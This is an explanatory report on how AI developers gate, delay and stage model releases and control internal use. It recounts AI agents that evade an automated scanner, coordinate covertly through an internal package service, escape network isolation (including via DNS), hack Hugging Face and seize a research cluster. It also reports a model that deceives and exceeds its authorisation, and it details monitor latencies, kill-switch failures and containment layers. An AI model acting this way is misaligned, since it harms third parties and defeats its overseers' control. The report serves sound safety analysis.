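Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards in place. For every earlier model, it had clearly ruled out that the model could seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could give such help. It therefore applied what its policy then called AI Safety Level 3, which combined classifiers to detect help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need the higher level.

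The policy determined how Anthropic could sell its best model, though nobody outside the company saw a delay. Anthropic's reasoning was the same as OpenAI's about Astra fifteen months later, but Anthropic had the protections ready when it announced the finding. OpenAI had also begun preparing early in biology, setting out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold. It cited this precedent when it slowed Astra.

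OpenAI publicly delayed its open-weight model twice in 2025. The company had first planned to publish it in early summer. In June, Altman put it off until later in the summer, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the release due the following week, he postponed it again, this time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas before a release that could not be undone.

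OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. Its researchers had further trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. They concluded that even this version did not reach High. Unlike in the Mythos and Astra cases, the hold ended because tests suggested the model was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

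Google has also held back a model for safety tests. In May 2025, it announced Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spends longer on hard problems, and said it would take extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice. Trusted testers got access first, and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got a version on 1 August, about ten weeks after the announcement. Google limited subscribers' daily requests, so a shortage of computing power may also have slowed the wider release.

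Meta's best-known delay was over performance rather than safety. In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Outsiders would find it hard to notice a safety delay at Meta or xAI unless the company announced it. A developer that hasn't given a launch date can wait a month without explaining why, so the public record of delays is probably incomplete.

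### Were the holds really about safety?

Sceptics have suspected since at least 2019 that developers withhold models partly to advertise them. In February of that year, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and the decision got a lot of press attention. OpenAI released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Kobie mentions this episode in her report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

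The publicity explanation fits Mythos Preview better than it fits the other launches. Publicity may have made Anthropic's decision easier, but it isn't needed to explain it. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to sell is very effective advertising, and two months later Anthropic priced Fable 5 at twice as much as its Opus models. But a company can also benefit from publicity about a real danger, and AISI's tests gave independent evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking networks. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales.

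The publicity for GPT-6 Astra was more mixed. Only weeks after other OpenAI models had attacked a real company, OpenAI announced that this model might be able to break into well-defended systems. The announcement could attract customers who wanted a powerful model, but it could equally draw scrutiny from regulators.

Reece suggests that the story about GPT-6.1 Astra was timed to lower expectations before DevDay, since OpenAI's head of safety systems had given the *Journal* an interview. He is probably right about the timing, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI had no upgraded Astra to show at its own conference. A company seeking flattering publicity would also be unlikely to say that its new model was more deceptive than its old one.

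Outside pressure is a more plausible additional motive. Kobie lists several recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, or leaked images from ChatGPT users. AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also due at the White House the day after the announcement. Releasing a model more likely to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing that week. Even if embarrassment contributed, OpenAI held the model back because it was unsafe, but it might have been more lenient under less pressure.

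Limited computing power may have made a small release of Mythos Preview more attractive, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted the model to cybersecurity work by organisations it had chosen. Fable 5's high price suggests that models of this class are expensive to run, and a developer that can't serve a large model to everyone has an obvious reason to start with a few customers. But a company whose only problem was capacity would normally raise the price or limit usage, and would sell what it had to whoever paid most.

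The compute explanation has somewhat more support in Astra's case. Wallstreetcn, which published 杨's report, reported in a 5 September headline that paying users had been shut out of Astra on its first day and that Altman had apologised. That could be a sign of too little capacity, although OpenAI was also opening access in stages. Scarce capacity might explain a few days of waiting in September, but it poorly explains a slowdown that began with a test result in August, particularly since OpenAI was keeping large training runs idle at the time.

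The alternative, commercial explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation is that OpenAI skipped an upgrade that would soon have been out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI says it scored higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas reports. If OpenAI knew in September that such a model was nearly ready, it gave up less than it seemed to by cancelling 6.1, which could have tipped a close decision. But that would not explain why OpenAI chose to disclose 6.1's particular faults when it could have just skipped a version number.

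The short holds don't necessarily support sceptics who doubt that the companies were seriously worried, because the developers launched within weeks instead of waiting until their safeguards were precise. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that Fable 5's safeguards were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would send some legitimate work to the weaker model. OpenAI expected GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. According to Newsroom America, it accepted that tighter restrictions would block some legitimate security research.

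A crude filter that blocks too much is quicker to build than one that can distinguish attackers from defenders. Developers can therefore release a delayed model sooner by blocking more requests, including some from legitimate users, so a short delay doesn't mean they weren't seriously concerned about misuse. Stricter filters don't help when a model misbehaves on innocent tasks, which may be why OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it with them.

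A short hold leaves less time to find problems the developer isn't already looking for. OpenAI strengthened Astra's defences against known kinds of misuse in four weeks, but AISI's account of Astra's attacks outside the exercise did not appear until 25 days after release.

Each delay in the table runs from the public announcement of a hold to the first release afterward, even if only some customers got access at first. These figures understate how long the developers had the models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. The table omits the pause in general releases that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November because it is too recent to measure.

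| Model | Reason for the hold | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No visible hold; policy required stronger safeguards because weapons-related ability could not be ruled out | None | Safeguards were on at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Extra safety evaluations | 73 days | Release to subscribers on Google's top plan |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | More safety tests before an irreversible release | 25 days | Tests found no High ability |
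| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities; Anthropic's discretion | 63 days | Fable 5, a public model of the same class with rerouting |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber ability; written policy | 27 days | Leaders judged the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authorisation; OpenAI's judgement | Never released; 50 days to its replacement | GPT-6.2 Astra, with alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's |

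## How do staged releases work?

A developer can often make a partial release while it is still working on its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to vetted cyber defenders before releasing it to paying customers, and for most of two months only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. In terms of the conditional that describes a release gate, the developer splits D, the way of release, into narrower ways and judges the safeguards for each separately. Vetted defenders can have a model that answers dangerous requests because the developer relies on trust and monitoring instead of refusals.

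A developer can divide a release by user, ability, product or time, and most staged releases combine several of these. It can choose which users to admit, or admit everyone but block or weaken certain answers. It can also make the same model behave differently for the same customer, depending on the product. OpenAI, for example, relaxes GPT-6.1 Terra's cyber refusals for approved customers in its Responses API but not in its Chat Completions API. Access usually widens over time. On 5 November, OpenAI gave its newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few customers and began opening the previous one to everyone in the same access tier, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

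None of these divisions limits what a thief gets by stealing the weights.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released version 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on 9 November. As in earlier versions, they share one underlying model, and only Fable is open to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do security work or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos.

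Fable 5.2, like Fable 5, passes many risky requests to a less capable model. Flagged cyber requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Most Claude applications switch models automatically, but companies that use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves.

Honest users lose less from this than from a refusal, since they still get an answer, so Anthropic can flag more requests. It does flag many, and acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

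The substitute has to be too weak to do serious harm, which rules out Anthropic's newer models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. This is probably why Anthropic still uses Opus 4.8 for flagged cyber requests. The gap between Fable and its substitute grows with each new version of Fable, so users lose more capability when a harmless request is flagged by mistake.

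Most of the other changes since version 5 have made the models easier to get or use. In June, only select partners could use Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from legost.in, gives Fable's original price per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| | Version 5, June 2026 | Version 5.2, November 2026 |
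|---|---|---|
| Who can get Mythos | Partners that Anthropic selected | Organisations that apply and pass vetting |
| Model that answers flagged cyber requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Model that answers flagged biology requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable's price per million tokens, input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |

The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance in other work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

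Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeats Fable's safeguards gives an ordinary customer something close to Mythos. Anthropic therefore needs to detect misuse afterwards, and by default it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is also preparing a system to monitor data stored on customers' own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, which leaves Anthropic less to examine if misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions.

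### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Mythos to a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview would go to eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

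Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners paid little at first. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, partners were to tell one another what they learned, as far as they could.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity AI program, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Applicants had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, but Anthropic named neither the organisations nor the countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands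 Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals access to its other models with fewer restrictions. A Korean news report by 정 (2026), *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, describes the three tiers of the new programme:

- Defensive access is for companies, public bodies and universities that run security centres or analyse flaws.
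- Red-team access also covers simulated attacks, but still restricts work that could cause damage on a large scale.
- Specialised access is for a few organisations that test the protections of critical systems such as power grids, air traffic and transfers between banks.

Glasswing members moved straight into the specialised tier. Anthropic vets new applicants for that tier together with the US government. Customers accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) explains.

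### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
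| Who can apply | Not applicable | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Astra's cyber safeguards | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Advanced cyber requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for the first two columns and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, for the third. The requests involved tasks such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. For Blue access, OpenAI removed the filters around Sol but kept the refusals it had trained into the model, and those refusals alone stopped 98% of the requests. Blue may still help a lot with everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover.

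GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised research into software flaws. OpenAI rates both models Critical and says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside security company, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI first released it only to selected Red customers, who by default can use its API only from networks OpenAI has approved.

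Vetting a customer doesn't stop the model from attacking the wrong target. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one server but not the one next to it. OpenAI tested for this with honeypots, as it had with Astra. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no such attacks when it included the instructions.

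Approved customers still face restrictions. Even Red doesn't remove every refusal, and customers can't resell their access or build it into products for others. The reduced safeguards also don't apply until an approved customer turns them on. Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI monitors use, and in August it "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to turn on a reviewer that can block an agent's risky actions before they run. Since this was only a recommendation, a careless team could go without the reviewer.

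Google's Fairwind Program similarly offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

### Does a head start help defenders?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers widely have it. The argument for letting defenders go first has four steps. Vetted defenders find flaws, maintainers fix them, users install the fixes, and only then do similar abilities spread. For any one flaw, the head start works if

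> time to find + time to fix + time to install < time until attackers get similar abilities.

*Finding flaws.* The evidence for this step is very strong. Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. 정 reports that by July the total across all severities had passed 129,000, including 33,000 high-risk flaws. Many of these are probably real. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were genuine and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

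Defenders can find many flaws with one model and still miss some that attackers will use, and a stronger model can find more. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. By November, according to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 flaws in Firefox, all high-severity and previously unknown. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. So a head start with one model mainly protects against attackers whose model is about as strong, and defenders need another head start with the next model.

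How quickly flaws are fixed depends on who owns the code. Mozilla could fix Firefox itself, and companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

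The 14% figure is low partly because the project was only 45 days old, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released quietly. But it accepts that the low number also reflects a shortage of people to do the work. In October, experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also saw fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

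*Installing the fixes.* Anthropic's figures for open-source software track flaws only until they are patched, so they don't show how many users are protected. Its update says only that users often take a long time to install a fix. Until they do, the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Astra had the patches to work from when it got its perfect score on ExploitBench. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

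*Staying ahead of attackers.* Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and by convention users get about 45 more days before the details become public. A flaw reported on 7 April could go through both stages in 59 days, just before Anthropic released Fable 5 on day 63, but one still unpatched on 22 May could not finish in time. But Fable 5 had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers its full abilities. The more important date is when attackers can get a similar model without working safeguards.

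Models with downloadable weights will probably set that date, since users can remove their safeguards and such models have been following the best closed ones within months. If one took six months to match Mythos Preview, it would have arrived in early October. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A six-month head start would have been long enough for companies that could fix and update their own software quickly, but too short for much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on.

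Even a short head start helps defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been fixed. But the spread of downloadable models weakens the case for keeping restrictions in place indefinitely. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, refusing honest researchers the same ability does much less to slow attackers. Strict limits then make sense mainly for newer models that can do more.

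### Who gets access

Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies. The partners got months to secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products themselves. Anthropic argues that flaws in these companies' software endanger billions of people, so fixing them first protects the most users. That is a good reason to include Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for favouring one security vendor over another.

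Both companies have since tried to help defenders with less money. Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help, according to *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. These offers address the complaint about cost better than the one about time, because a small utility that gets access months later has still missed most of the head start. It may also lack the staff to fix what the model finds.

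Wider access is fairer, but it gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure per year is about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. Security keys and approved networks lower the risk from each organisation, but they do little against a dishonest employee or an intruder who already controls an approved computer. The developer therefore also has to monitor what approved users do. This is difficult because a penetration test looks much like a real attack, and the main difference is whether the target's owner agreed to it.

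Tighter vetting shuts out people who do useful work. An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but can't normally get Red, and in OpenAI's August test Blue made almost no difference to advanced requests. In its August announcement, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, so the rules have since become stricter for people without an employer to vouch for them. Even for approved researchers, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. OpenAI fixed much of this in the next model, but only researchers it had already approved benefited.

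## What must be in place before a developer uses the model itself?

Staged releases control which outsiders can use a model, but the developer's own staff get it first. They train it, test it and often use it in their work for weeks or months before any customer has access. Conditions that apply only at public release can't prevent harm during that period, so Anthropic and OpenAI have added earlier ones. OpenAI added most of its earlier conditions only after July 2026, when a model it never planned to release broke into another company's systems.

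### Risks before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful models can endanger the public while only the developer has them. This makes them different from products such as cars or toys, which mainly endanger their users and can sensibly be tested just before launch. The dangers before a model's release include theft, unauthorised action by the model, and misuse by employees for ideological or practical reasons.

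A developer can reduce the risks from its staff and from the model's own actions by ending internal use, but the risk of theft remains because the weights are valuable even when nobody is running them. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

With an early gate, the developer has to decide with less information. Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer has to rely on forecasts. Before internal use, it can test the model, but that requires running it, often with the safeguards off. Containment therefore has to be ready before anyone knows whether the model needs it.

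### The first internal gates

Claude Mythos Preview passed a gate of this kind, a 24-hour alignment review that was Anthropic's first before wide internal use of a model. Anthropic arranged the review because early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable.

A one-day review can catch frequent misbehaviour but is poorly suited to finding rare misbehaviour, which was the main worry with Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the model's rare misaligned actions could be "very concerning" because it was so good at hacking. The system card describes a few such actions by early internal versions, as well as problems that Anthropic found in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model.

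OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development. The rule applies "irrespective of deployment plans", so the company can't avoid it by promising to keep the model in-house.

OpenAI has also paused internal use of a model without citing that rule. In July, it said the model, which was built to work on its own for long periods, had deliberately got round an automated scanner while staff were using it. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result, so the company rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

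### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack mainly to a research model that it calls Internal Model 1. During training runs in May and June, OpenAI gave many of the model's agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The agents got around both restrictions by using Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They left each other messages in its files and made it send internet requests for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded when Artifactory crashed on 4 July did not realise its significance.

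OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Some were stuck on tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later obtained some private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led staff to stop the tests.

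Conditions on release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI did not intend to release Internal Model 1. The Critical rule did not apply either, because the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A threshold high enough to justify halting development was evidently too high to identify every model that needed close monitoring during testing.

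OpenAI's preparation for release contributed to the danger. The company ran the tests partly to decide which safeguards its models would need for deployment, and it reduced the safeguards during testing to see what the models could do. It did not use the monitors that read models' reasoning in many other internal settings. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The second finding probably makes the monitors look better than they are, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

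### What OpenAI changed in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. While its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, OpenAI trained on a smaller scale and looked for evidence that its models behaved as intended.

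Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the possible Critical rating for Astra was a second reason for them. The two-week pause seems to have been voluntary, because the written rule required safeguards only for a Critical model. OpenAI acknowledged that it now needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

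OpenAI also now requires code written by a model to run in a more strongly isolated environment on its research systems, and it designed the network so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest requirements apply to Astra and to all cyber research. Many of those projects were still paused in August until staff could move them to the new systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

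Monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Under a new rule, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

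The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, which is right for the same reason that OpenAI was right to act when it could not rule out a Critical rating. But the half hour comes on top of the time it takes to send the alert. The company aims to do that within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, so an agent could carry on for about an hour even if every target were met. Staff could still interrupt most attacks like those on AISI's hardest network, where GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, but they would be too late to stop an agent from sending out a stolen password.

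### The September pause

Another escape soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved search sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.

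Detection was much faster than in July, when more than a week passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert. The weak point was stopping the agent. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, and if so, staff should have paused it within half an hour. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed, which may explain the delay.

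OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and blocked the route at two independent layers. This response was much stricter than the actual harm, a few questions to a chatbot, would have justified. But the same route could have allowed more serious harm, and if a company pauses only after serious damage, it learns about its weak points too late to prevent that damage.

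### Safeguards for each stage

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 describes how the main protections change as the model gains access to more systems.

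| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

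In the research stage, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Staff train frontier models offline behind three barriers: a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which is a good argument for having more than one barrier.

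The company also built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so the Control Room would not have shortened any time that staff spent deciding what to do in September. To avoid such delays, a separate change now stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

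The move to internal deployment is the riskiest step, and OpenAI calls it a large change in risk. Staff take the model out of isolation and use it in their ordinary work, where its actions directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before this step, the company tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, replays past coding tasks to see how it behaves, and checks how easily monitors can follow it. It also installs the public version's classifiers against cyber and biological misuse. Employees who use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, are normally expected to turn on a reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

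These conditions are sensible, but they give a model access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive systems on less evidence than the company requires for release. OpenAI does more alignment and safety testing before external deployment, and it waits until that stage to bring in outside testers for its most capable models and publish a system card. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision to begin internal use but apparently doesn't have to. That decision therefore depends heavily on tests that newer models increasingly recognise as tests, and on monitors to catch whatever the tests miss.

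### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A model that is only deployed internally never has to meet the conditions for public release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that people at both companies were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

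One clear advantage of keeping a model in-house is that customers can't misuse it. The developer doesn't have to distinguish attackers from honest security researchers or find every jailbreak before criminals do. Outsiders could still benefit under one idea Mills describes, in which companies would offer products in areas such as science and mathematics but keep the underlying models to themselves.

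But the employees' main fear, as she reports it, is that the models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Keeping the models internal doesn't solve that. Internal Model 1 was internal-only and still harmed another company. A model with fewer users doesn't necessarily run as fewer agents, either. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A company with an internal-only policy still has to protect the weights, and it loses the launch as an occasion for outside testing. Anthropic did publish a system card for Mythos Preview without a general release, so a company can keep that part of the process.

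The policy would also give the developer a private lead, because it could use a model that nobody else has for its own research, including research on the next model. The lead is already considerable, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A responsible company might use such a lead for safety work, and METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection against theft. But METR also objects to a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems, and argues that the public needs to know what is coming to prepare for it. Some employees in Mills's report already fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Under an internal-only policy, those executives would keep control of the models, and fewer outsiders could check what they did.

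OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address the worry about releasing too soon, but the internal risk depends on the safeguards OpenAI published six days earlier. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, to allow more work on security.

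A developer can reasonably keep a model in-house until its safeguards are ready if customer misuse is the only unsolved problem. But a developer that can't control the model should not give it access to the company's source code and infrastructure either, so it would have to isolate the model or stop training it. The employees who want to halt training therefore have a more consistent position than those who would settle for internal use.

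## What does a delayed launch cost a developer, and what can it earn?

A developer that holds back a finished model loses the money the model would have earned in the meantime. The loss can be large, because a frontier model usually leads for only a few months. The developer can recover some of the loss by charging more for limited access, or by using the model in its own research while customers wait.

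### The cost of waiting

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $100 million in profit every week, and a better model would overtake it 12 weeks after its planned launch. If it launches on time, it earns $1.2 billion. If it launches four weeks late, it earns $800 million, so the delay costs $400 million, or a third of the model's value. In general, a model that would earn *r* a week for *L* weeks, but launches *d* weeks late, loses

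> *r* × *d*, which is a share *d* / *L* of its value.

These figures are plausible for a leading developer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16,956 million, or about $1.3 billion a week. An extra $100 million in weekly revenue would be about 8% of that, although the profit would be smaller. Twelve weeks is also realistic, since GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship for 75 days, or almost eleven weeks, before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra, but if the date was 7 August, the 27-day hold shortened its time as flagship by about a quarter.

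A delayed model loses less if its successor slips too. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra up to 47 more days as its flagship by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. In the illustrative example, the first model would earn its full $1.2 billion if its successor also slipped by four weeks. But the successor would start earning four weeks late, so the developer would only have moved the loss to its next model. If a rival's model will overtake the delayed one, the developer can't postpone that.

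Profit is unlikely to be the same every week. If customers adopt the model gradually, so that weekly profit rises steadily from zero, a four-week delay costs about 56% of the total profit instead of a third. With a fixed end date, a late launch cuts off the model's final weeks, which in this case are its most profitable. If most of the profit comes just after launch, the delay costs less than a third.

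The loss also depends on how much spare computing power the developer has. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. A company this short of capacity loses less by waiting than one with idle machines, because it would have had to rent expensive machines to serve the new model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's compute agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a delay could leave the company paying for machines that earn nothing.

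### Why a gate makes safeguards worth paying for

Suppose the model takes *T* weeks to finish and its safeguards take *S* weeks, counting from the same day. With a release gate, the launch has to wait for whichever takes longer:

> delay = *S* − *T* if *S* is greater than *T*, and zero otherwise.

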